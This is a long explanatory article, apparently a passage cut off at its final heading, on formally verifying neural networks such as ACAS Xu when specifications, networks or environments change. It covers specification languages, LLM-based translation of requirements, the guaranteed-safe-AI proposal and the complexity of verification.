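# Formal verification of learned AI systems when specifications change

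## What it means to prove something about a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every case from a stated set. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs, compilers and operating-system kernels, which people wrote and whose parts have known purposes. A training procedure, by contrast, produces a learned system by adjusting thousands or millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can tell just by looking at those numbers what the system will do on a new input. The system is still a definite mathematical function. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, much as a program does, so properties of it can in principle be proved.

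A requirement is a statement, in ordinary words, of what people want from the system. A specification is a requirement written in a formal language that a program can check, and a revision replaces one version of a specification with the next. A proof shows only that the system meets its specification. If the specification misstates the requirement, or people change their minds, the proof can be correct but useless.

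### Samples and sets

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether it can hold its course or should turn. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls it the field's oldest benchmark. The system's developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, and later trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as its test case.

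Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to run based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

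Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues say these cannot show that a network has no faulty behaviour, because the inputs are continuous and the simulations test only finitely many of them. Suppose every encounter supplied a hundred distinct test points for a single network, 150 million in all, spread evenly over the five inputs. That would give about 43 values per input, so over a distance range of 60,760 feet, neighbouring values would be more than 1,400 feet apart. The network is not guaranteed to behave sensibly between those values, since a small change to an input can sometimes change its output completely.

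Bollig illustrates the problem with two small networks that have the same layout and take two numbers each. A line of algebra shows that the first always returns the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. These results would satisfy a tester who wanted the larger input to within 0.1, but for 4 and 93 the network returns 92.79, which is off by 0.21. More samples would have helped here, but no number of samples could establish how the second network behaves on every input, as the algebra did for the first.

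A proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x lies between 0 and 2, and that one step covers infinitely many values of x. Verifying a network means chaining together many such steps. Testing still has the advantage of running the real software on the real machine, while a proof concerns a mathematical model of them.

### Networks, queries and verdicts

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers with no loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants, applies an activation function to each result, and passes the output to the next layer. The ACAS Xu networks use the activation function ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is in its active phase when z is at least 0, where it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z is below 0, where it outputs 0. Proofs are hard because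 ReLUs switch phase as the input changes, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 of them in six hidden layers. If every ReLU kept the same phase over the whole input set, the network would be one linear formula there and proofs would be easy.

One network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [-1, 1]. Its hidden layer computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), and its output is y = h1 + h2. The first specification is y ≤ 3.

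A verifier checks such a specification by answering a verification query, which is the question of whether any input in a set X gives an output in a set Y of undesired outputs. For the small network, X contains every pair (x1, x2) with both values in [-1, 1], and Y contains every y greater than 3. The property holds exactly when the answer is no. This double negative confuses people, so anyone auditing a verification should check early that Y contains the undesired outputs and not the desired ones.

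Property 3 of ACAS Xu has the same form. It requires that the network not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In Katz and colleagues' version, X contains the inputs with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Y contains the outputs in which clear of conflict has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours of computing. The guarantee is modest, because the network has to advise some turn but not necessarily the right one.

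A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Proved" means no input in X leads to Y. "Counterexample" comes with a concrete input that does. "Unknown" means the tool reached neither conclusion, often because time ran out. Many tools print "unsat" for proved and "sat" for counterexample, because the conditions they try to satisfy describe the bad outcome.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. The two are independent. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but incomplete. Scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this distinction. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification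 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

SobolBox, one of the entrants, shows why soundness deserves that weight. It samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and reports "unsat" if the range it has found does not overlap Y. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. It gave 115 of them on the ACAS Xu queries and received no penalties. On 21 queries about image-generating networks, it received two penalties, which the organisers give for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. A good record on one family of networks is evidence about that family, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict on the next network.

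SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the same competition, has the opposite limitation. It reports a property as proved only when its computed limits on the outputs rule out Y. If they don't, and it has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown". It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. The other 94 also have answers, because three stronger tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per query. An "unknown" therefore reflects the tool and its time limit, and is not evidence for or against the network. Even Reluplex, which is complete in theory, timed out in 2017 on property 7 and on four of the 45 networks for property 1.

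### Three families of method

Automated solving turns the query into a system of constraints and gives it to a program that searches for a solution. Each layer contributes linear equations, each ReLU contributes the condition that its output equals max(0, z), and X and Y contribute limits on the inputs and outputs. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. The search needs no human guidance but can take a lot of computing time, since a solver that fixed the ReLU phases one after another could have to check 2^300 combinations for a single ACAS Xu network. Practical solvers are faster because they rule out most combinations without checking them individually.

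Model checking suits systems that act repeatedly. It starts from a model of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for properties of sequences of states, such as "always" or "eventually within five steps". An algorithm searches the reachable states for a violation. Where that search is too large, bounded analysis checks all behaviours up to a fixed number of steps and gives no guarantee beyond that. ACAS Xu needs this kind of reasoning because its ten standard properties each concern one advisory at one instant. They don't establish that an aircraft obeying successive advisories will stay clear of the intruder, which depends on how both aircraft move in the meantime. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

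In theorem proving, a person or a program writes an argument in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Agda, and the assistant checks every step. The statements can be far more general than a query about one network. Cordeiro and colleagues list machine-checked results on whether training a simple network converges and on how well a trained network will do on new data. But theorem proving is clumsy for case-by-case arithmetic on 300 ReLUs, so it makes sense to combine it with a solver. The solver establishes a fact about the network, and the proof assistant uses that fact in an argument about the surrounding system. The specification language Vehicle connects network proofs to Agda in this way.

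### What can change after a proof

A proof is about a particular network, a set of inputs and a set of undesired outputs. If one of these changes, the old theorem is still true, but it may no longer be about the system in use or what people want from it.

When a specification changes, which old results carry over depends on how the old and new sets of acceptable outputs relate. Under ACAS Xu's property 2, clear of conflict should never get the worst score if the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues checked 36 networks, found counterexamples for 35 and proved the property for the other. The cause of the counterexamples was a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can push clear of conflict down the ranking even when the intruder is far away. This later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks and the airspace had not changed, but the judgement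 about which outputs belong in Y had, so the proof and the counterexamples no longer mattered. A stricter revision is more dangerous, because the old proof still looks relevant. Property 1 caps the score for clear of conflict at 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, and Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks. If engineers lowered the cap to 1,000, those proofs would not rule out scores between 1,000 and 1,500.

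Property 8 requires that when the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the network advise either weak left again or clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues found an input that violates this property, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the planned remedy was retraining. The same network had passed properties 3 and 4. Retraining to correct one kind of advice changes weights that all the advice depends on, so the proofs of properties 3 and 4 would then apply only to the old weights. Even without retraining, the deployed network can differ from the one that was verified. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a verifier usually checks a version of the network converted to a standard file format, and uses exact real arithmetic where the deployed program rounds. Researchers have found inputs on which the rounded version violates a property that a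 verifier had proved for the exact one.

The environment can change while the network and the requirement stay the same. Property 10 requires the network to advise clear of conflict for a far-away intruder, and its proof covers intruder speeds from 600 to 1,200 feet per second. If faster traffic enters the airspace at 1,300 feet per second, the network will still produce an advisory, and it may well be a good one, but the proof does not cover it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) defines the problem as determining whether a property that holds on one set of inputs still holds when new inputs are added. It treats a retrained network as a separate problem, as does *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021).

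A simple check can detect a wider input range by flagging any speed above 1,200. Other changes in the environment are harder to notice because they keep every number inside X but alter what the numbers stand for. For example, the ACAS Xu networks expect angles measured counter-clockwise. If a technician fitted a sensor that reports them clockwise, the readings could still fall in the proved range, but the network would give advice for the mirror image of the actual encounter.

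## Writing a requirement that a machine can check

A specification for a learned system can cover the inputs near a given input, a region of inputs, pairs of inputs, or entire runs over time. The more ambitious kinds usually come closer to what people want but are harder to verify. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies".

### Four kinds of specification

Local robustness requires that small changes to one chosen input x₀ have only small effects on the output of a network f:

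∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

Every input within distance ε of x₀ must give an output within δ of the output at x₀. The distance is usually the largest change to any single input number. For a classifier, the requirement is instead that every such input gets the same label as x₀.

The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), returns 1 at x₀ = (0.5, 0). If each input can change by up to 0.1, the inputs to both ReLUs stay positive, so y equals 2·x1. The output then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the specification holds for δ = 0.2 but fails for δ = 0.1. This result covers one small square, and every other point needs its own proof. Local robustness is popular largely because any labelled test image can serve as x₀, so it requires no knowledge of the application.

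An input-output rule covers a region that an engineer has described by its meaning. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which forbids "clear of conflict" (COC) when the intruder is dead ahead and closing, looks like this:

∀x ∈ X: min(f_i(x) for i ≠ COC) < f_COC(x)

In words, for every encounter in X, at least one turn must score lower than clear of conflict, where the lowest score wins. A counterexample is an encounter where clear of conflict scores no higher than any of the four turns, which gives four conditions joined by "and". Property 10 requires clear of conflict to win, so a counterexample needs only one turn to beat it, and the conditions are joined by "or". Robustness queries for classifiers also use "or", as Ladner and colleagues note, because any wrong label counts as a violation. If someone writes "and" by mistake in these cases, the verifier searches only for inputs on which every alternative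 beats the required output, and it may report "proved" for a faulty network.

A hyperproperty compares two or more inputs. Monotonicity is a common one:

∀x, x′: (x1 ≤ x1′ and x2 = x2′) ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

This formula requires that raising the first input while holding the second fixed never lowers the output. A bank might want a credit score to behave this way as income rises. A counterexample must be a pair of inputs, because no single input can violate the formula. Global robustness is also a hyperproperty. It takes the local formula and lets x₀ range over all inputs. In its simplest form, this is too strict for classifiers, because any classifier that changes its label somewhere has inputs arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the boundary. Practical versions therefore apply only to inputs where the network's top score has a clear lead.

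A temporal property for a self-driving car, with G for "always" and F≤5 for "eventually within five steps", could be:

G(pedestrian ahead ⇒ F≤5 braking)

In words, whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes within five steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives an example for software agents built on language models, that authentication must come before data access. The survey interprets such formulas over finite runs, since an agent's plan ends. Suppose a recording stops two steps after a pedestrian appears and the car has not yet braked. On the finite reading, the car has violated the rule because the run contains no braking step. An engineer who treats the recording as the start of a longer run would call the verdict open. The specification must state which reading applies.

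### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Verifiers read these formulas from a file. The common format for queries about networks is VNN-LIB, and each VNN-LIB file accompanies one or more networks stored in ONNX, a standard format for trained models. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) identify four faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It had no way to state which kind of numbers the verifier should assume. It also had no formal semantics to define exactly what mathematical problem a file represents, so nobody could prove that a verifier solves the right problem.

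Daggitt (2025) announced the new standard in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. After a line with the version number, a query declares its networks and then lists conditions on their inputs and outputs. The following query compares an old and a retrained version of the small network:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network new
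  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input V real [1,2])
  (declare-output W real [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] -1.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -1.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== X[0,0] V[0,0]) (== X[0,1] V[0,1])))
(assert (or (> (- W[0,0] Y[0,0]) 0.1)
            (> (- Y[0,0] W[0,0]) 0.1)))
```

The conditions describe a counterexample, which is a single input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than 0.1. Separate queries about each network could not rule out such an input. Even if they proved that each network's output always lies between 0 and 2, the outputs could still differ by as much as 2 on the same input. Proving jointly that no counterexample exists also lets engineers carry a bound from the old network to the new one. If the old output never exceeds 2, the new output never exceeds 2.1.

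Before version 2.0, people posed a question about two networks by merging them into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that merging prevents a verifier from sharing limits computed for one copy with the other. The line `isomorphic-to` declares that the two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining or rounding the weights to save memory. The alternative, `equal-to`, declares two copies of the same model file, which monotonicity and global robustness require.

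The word `real` in the query explicitly allows the verifier to use exact arithmetic, although the deployed network rounds. To account for rounding, the author writes a type such as `float32` instead. The file does not identify a particular model, because the user pairs each declared name with an ONNX file when starting the verifier. Engineers therefore do not have to rewrite the query after every re-export, but nobody can tell from the query alone which network was verified.

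Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, though tools fell back on the 1.0 files for constructs they did not support. The language still cannot express "for every x there is some x′ such that", because a query can only ask whether some combination of inputs meets all the conditions. It also has no operators for time.

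### When the formula misses the point

A formal specification may not match the requirement it is meant to express. For example, a digit classifier should not change its answer when the image still shows the same digit. The usual specification requires the answer to stay the same when every pixel can change by up to ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ε = 0.5, a 3 and an 8 can both turn into the same uniform grey square, which the classifier would have to label as both digits. A smaller ε can still cause problems. If a sloppy 4 is nearly closed at the top, a verifier may return a "counterexample" that most people would read as a 9, so the network violates the specification by giving a reasonable answer.

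The same neighbourhood is also too small. Shifting a white stroke one pixel to the side changes some pixels from 0 to 1, which puts the image far outside the neighbourhood for any reasonable ε, yet a person sees the same digit. A proof of local robustness therefore does not cover a slightly off-centre scan.

Text has a similar problem. Networks that process language first turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly reflects its meaning, and a verifier can prove properties of all the points in a box around that embedding. Suppose the requirement is that a chatbot recognises when somebody sincerely asks whether it is a machine. A box around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" contains many points that correspond to no sentence. It may include "You're not a robot, are you glad?", which asks something else, and leave out a paraphrase of the original question. Anyone judging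 such a proof should ask to see sentences from inside and just outside the box.

Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend starting with a requirement on the whole system, stated in physical quantities such as the distance between a car and an obstacle, and deriving from it what the learned component has to get right. This is good advice, but it requires a model of roads, brakes and people, and that model can be wrong too.

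### Translation by language models

Most people who know what they want from a system cannot write temporal logic, so a language model is a natural choice for translating their requirements. Much of the evidence on such translation comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one file defines the possible actions and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for actions that reach the goal.

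Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *Planetarium* to test whether a translation describes the right problem. Their checker turns the generated file and a reference file into graphs, adds the facts that each goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match, ignoring object names. A program could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o produced, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Some of these failures were fairly superficial. Models kept adding object types that the domains did not use, and scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake.

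Dantas and colleagues cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. That range is out of date, at least on this benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) applied Planetarium's equivalence check to about 60 problems, with up to three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right, GPT-5.5 got between 93.2% and 98.3%, and the small model GPT-4.1-mini got between 26.7% and 41.7%.

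These were tidy descriptions in three well-known domains, and the models received a correct list of possible actions. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems with durations and numerical quantities. On these, the two strong models passed all the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases but reproduced the reference file in only 7% to 25%. The comparison with the reference file rejects some harmless differences in encoding, so the true error rate is unknown. One of the automatic checks, a language model that compared the file with the description, agreed with a human judge on only 13 of 24 files.

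Informal language is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals for video-game tests and other planning tasks from colleagues at their planning company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the vocabulary provided. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* reports that six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. However, each model wrote formulas for two to four of the inexpressible goals. These are the errors to worry about, because a verifier would accept such a formula and prove a result that nobody had asked for.

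The most detailed study of how to improve a translation, *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns specifications for ordinary programs, written in the proof language Lean. In its system, VeriSpecGen, a language model first splits a description into small requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the answer, and that a stated rule breaks ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement: correct answers the specification should accept, wrong answers it should reject, and invalid inputs it should rule out. Lean checks the draft specification against each test, and a language model judges only the tests Lean cannot decide.

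Suppose the tie-breaking rule picks 1 from the list [1, 2], but the draft also accepts 2. VeriSpecGen keeps a map from tests to requirements, so it can trace the failure to the tie-breaking rule and have the model rewrite only that clause. Once a draft passes every test, the model writes more tests to try to break it.

Ye and colleagues removed parts of VeriSpecGen to see which ones mattered. The scores are percentages on the Verina benchmark, and VeriSpecGen was never given the benchmark's own tests.

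| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision based on the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision based on tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without the final hostile tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Self-judged revision helped Opus and hurt Qwen, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the weaker model's poor judgement. Revision raises the score when the model fixes more wrong specifications than it spoils right ones. Opus started with 59 right and 41 wrong in every hundred, so to gain 13 it must have fixed at least 32% of the wrong ones. Qwen started with about 29 right and 71 wrong, so to end up lower it must have spoiled right specifications at more than 2.4 times the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. Its loss of 2.3 points is small enough that chance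 may explain it, but chance is a less likely explanation for its loss of 8.4 points with tests alone. A failed test that isn't linked to a requirement leaves the model guessing which clause to change, and Qwen could make wrong guesses over as many as 25 rounds.

In the VeriSpecGen experiments, the expected answers for the tests came from a program written by a language model. If that program is based on a misreading of the description, the tests can introduce the same error into the specification. The tasks were also small programming problems with a definite right answer, so a score of 86.6% is little evidence of how well VeriSpecGen would handle requirements for a car or an agent. The list of small requirements and the tests are still useful, because a person who cannot read Lean can check both before approving a specification.

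### Why specifications keep changing

Requirements engineers write what a proof depends on as D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the assumptions D about the domain hold and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then the requirement R is met. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply this to learned systems in *From Failure to Alignment*. They consider three explanations when a system fails in a realistic situation. The assumptions may be incomplete, the requirement may be vague or unrealistic, or the machine may not behave as specified, which is the only one of the three that is an ordinary bug.

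Bennaceur and colleagues used a driving simulator to study a car that brakes for pedestrians. The detector recognised adults fairly well but consistently missed children. The engineers had assumed that pedestrians would be visible without asking how small or poorly lit they could be. The researchers then tried several remedies. A larger detector was more accurate but took 28% longer per image, and at short distances the car still braked too late. Further training on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Separately, a rule that starts gentle braking at 30% confidence and full braking above 85% reduced child collisions to 2 in 25 runs. The researchers also rewrote the requirement, adding limits on visibility, thresholds for delay and confidence, and weaker guarantees for uncertain cases.

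These simulations had few runs, five per type of pedestrian in the fog experiment, and they prove nothing about the braking system in general. But they show why revision is normal. Nobody had thought to specify a minimum pedestrian height until the car hit a simulated child. Revision may also continue without a clear end. One change that reduced missed detections led to more unnecessary braking, and Bennaceur and colleagues leave open when such a cycle ends.

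Engineers can easily abuse the domain D by narrowing it until almost any proof succeeds, for example by declaring that the car never drives in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog as outside the car's domain and 50% fog as inside it. That choice is a judgement about where people will drive, which verification cannot settle. A narrower domain is legitimate only if something keeps the car out of the excluded conditions, so each version of a specification needs a record where others can see what changed and why. The entries below are invented for a car of this kind.

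| What to record | Example entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Requirement in words | The car does not hit pedestrians at marked crossings |
| Formula or query file | G(pedestrian within 20 m ⇒ F≤5 braking), read over finite runs |
| Assumptions about the domain | Pedestrians at least 0.8 m tall; fog up to 50%; dry road |
| Input range | Speeds from 0 to 50 km/h; daylight images only |
| What was verified | Checksums of the model and query files; ONNX and VNN-LIB versions |
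| Reason for the change | Version 1 did not mention fog, and the car missed children in it |
| Counterexamples set aside | Two runs in extreme fog, with the name of the person who excluded them |

Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave out the format versions, even though a query's meaning depends on them. The last row matters most to an auditor because, without a record of the excluded runs, a specification weakened to get a proof looks the same as one that was corrected.

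### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to build the safety case for powerful AI on this kind of reasoning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. In the notation above, the world model corresponds to D and the safety specification formalises R.

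Critics object that this only moves the risk into the world model, which may omit something important, and the specification, which may permit something harmful. The evidence in this section partly supports them. Dantas and colleagues warn that passing verification against a wrong formula creates false assurance, and the braking car failed because of an assumption about visibility that its designers had not examined. For a system that gives medical advice or runs a company, the environment includes human bodies and human behaviour, and nobody has a model of those that could support a proof about long-term harm.

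Proponents reply that the world model does not have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. The model should cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow more behaviour than the real world does as a precaution. Developers who are unsure which world model is right can use several, or a probability distribution over them.

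Cautious assumptions restrict what a system can do, and the braking car shows by how much. A modeller who cannot predict pedestrians can assume that one might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, and ignoring reaction time, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only below about 32 km/h. If the assumed distance is 1 metre, the limit falls to about 14 km/h. Neither guarantee requires a theory of why people cross the road. So the reply works where a crude, pessimistic model still leaves the system useful, as it may for a car in a town centre or a controller with a few physical limits. For a general-purpose assistant, a model pessimistic enough to be trusted would probably rule out most of what people want the assistant to do.

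## Finding out whether the question can be decided at all

A question about a class of systems is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in finite time. Decidable questions differ in complexity, which is how fast the time or memory they need can grow with the size of the query. Decidability and complexity results concern the worst case over a whole class, so they predict little about any one network. They help identify which changes to a system or specification make verification fundamentally harder, and which questions no tool can answer in every case.

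### Why ReLU queries are hard

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean within a polynomial of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verification queries on ReLU networks are NP-complete. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

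The first half has to show that a "yes" answer, meaning that a counterexample exists, has short evidence. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself, since anyone can run the network on it. But they didn't show that its numbers are short enough to write down, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of ReLU phases as the evidence. Once the active ReLUs are guessed, the network is a linear formula, and each guess adds one linear inequality. The remaining problem is a linear program, which asks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution and can be solved in polynomial time.

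The small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with inputs between -1 and 1 and the specification y ≤ 3, has four phase patterns. If both ReLUs are active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, y equals x1 + x2, and if only the second is, y equals x1 - x2. Neither can exceed 2. If both are inactive, y is 0. Each pattern gives a linear program, and the four together prove the property. The proof had to cover every pattern, although one would have been enough to show a violation, and n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns. Proving a property is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer, here a violation, has short evidence.

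With 20 ReLUs there are about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. More generally, Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. Their expanded article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing bound on the size of counterexamples, so the evidence that Katz and colleagues proposed works after all.

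The second half of the proof has to show that other NP problems translate into network queries. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" is 1 - a, and the clause "a or b or c" is 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c), which equals 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up the values of all m clauses counts how many are satisfied, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives the output m.

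A network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, such as 0.5. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x + ε - 1) for each input x, with a tiny ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so the test lets 0.5 through, which breaks the translation. For example, the contradiction "X and not X" can be written as two clauses, each repeating its one term three times. At x = 0.5, both clauses come to 1 - ReLU(1 - 1.5) = 1, so x = 0.5 counts as a solution to a formula that has none. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ - x) + ReLU(x - ½) - ½ to equal 0, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later fixed the problem slightly differently.

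Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their network adds up the distances of n inputs from ½ and subtracts a penalty for each unsatisfied clause. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, each distance is at most ½, so the output reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The problem also stays NP-hard when the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

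In practice, the difficulty of a query depends largely on how many ReLUs can switch phase within the input set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes this number as governing how much computation complete solvers need. That helps explain why the strongest tools in the 2026 competition could settle every ACAS Xu query. An NP-completeness result is therefore a poor reason not to try a verifier.

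### Repeating a small network

Many systems, such as controllers, apply the same network repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues studied a very small ReLU network whose output becomes its next input. The network has four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in any layer. They asked whether any starting point in a set X ever leads into a set Y.

If the query has a step limit written in unary, as tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is like NP except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, even when X contains only one starting point. Running the network from that point will eventually reveal a violation if there is one, but no program can always confirm that there is none.

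The difference between unary and binary matters because a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 tally marks but only ten binary digits. Each additional binary digit doubles the limit and so can double the simulation required. The binary case is NEXP-complete and therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while the unary case is NP-complete and is only widely believed to have none.

The proofs use neural networks that imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. Bournez and colleagues built a width-4 network to imitate any given machine, so a program that decided the unbounded question would also decide whether the machine halts.

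To imitate the machine, the network has to store a tape in a few numbers. An encoding that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991 writes the tape as a base-4 fraction using only the digits 1 (for a 0 on the tape) and 3 (for a 1). The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. Ordinary binary fractions don't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but different tapes, and because reading the first bit would require a sudden jump that a ReLU network cannot make.

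Valid codes that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function to climb from 1 to 3:

first digit = 1 + 8·ReLU(x - ½) - 8·ReLU(x - ¾)

For 55/64 this gives 3. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit gives 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4 and encodes the rest of the tape. The network's first number stores the tape to the left of the machine's head. Its second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and its third is scratch space.

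The fourth number is needed for verification because the set X in a query is normally a box, and most points in a box are not valid codes. At x = 0.6, for instance, the formula above returns 1.8, which is not a digit. From such a point the network could reach Y and produce a counterexample that corresponds to no run of the Turing machine. The network cannot convert its inputs to valid codes first, because any continuous map from a box into the set of valid codes sends the whole box to a single code. Instead, it detects invalid codes by computing an error at each step, which is 0 if the leading digit is a 1 or a 3 and positive otherwise (0.4 at x = 0.6). The fourth number stores the largest error so far, so once it is positive it stays positive, and Y contains only points where it is 0.

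This construction needs exact arithmetic, because each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4, and a standard 64-bit number has room for about 26 base-4 digits. It also needs a network that stretches distances, which a designer can forbid. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks which never stretch distances avoid the two harder results. For a practitioner, the main lesson is that limiting the number of steps changes what is possible, but narrowing a network to four neurons per layer doesn't make verification easy.

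### Smooth activations and rounded numbers

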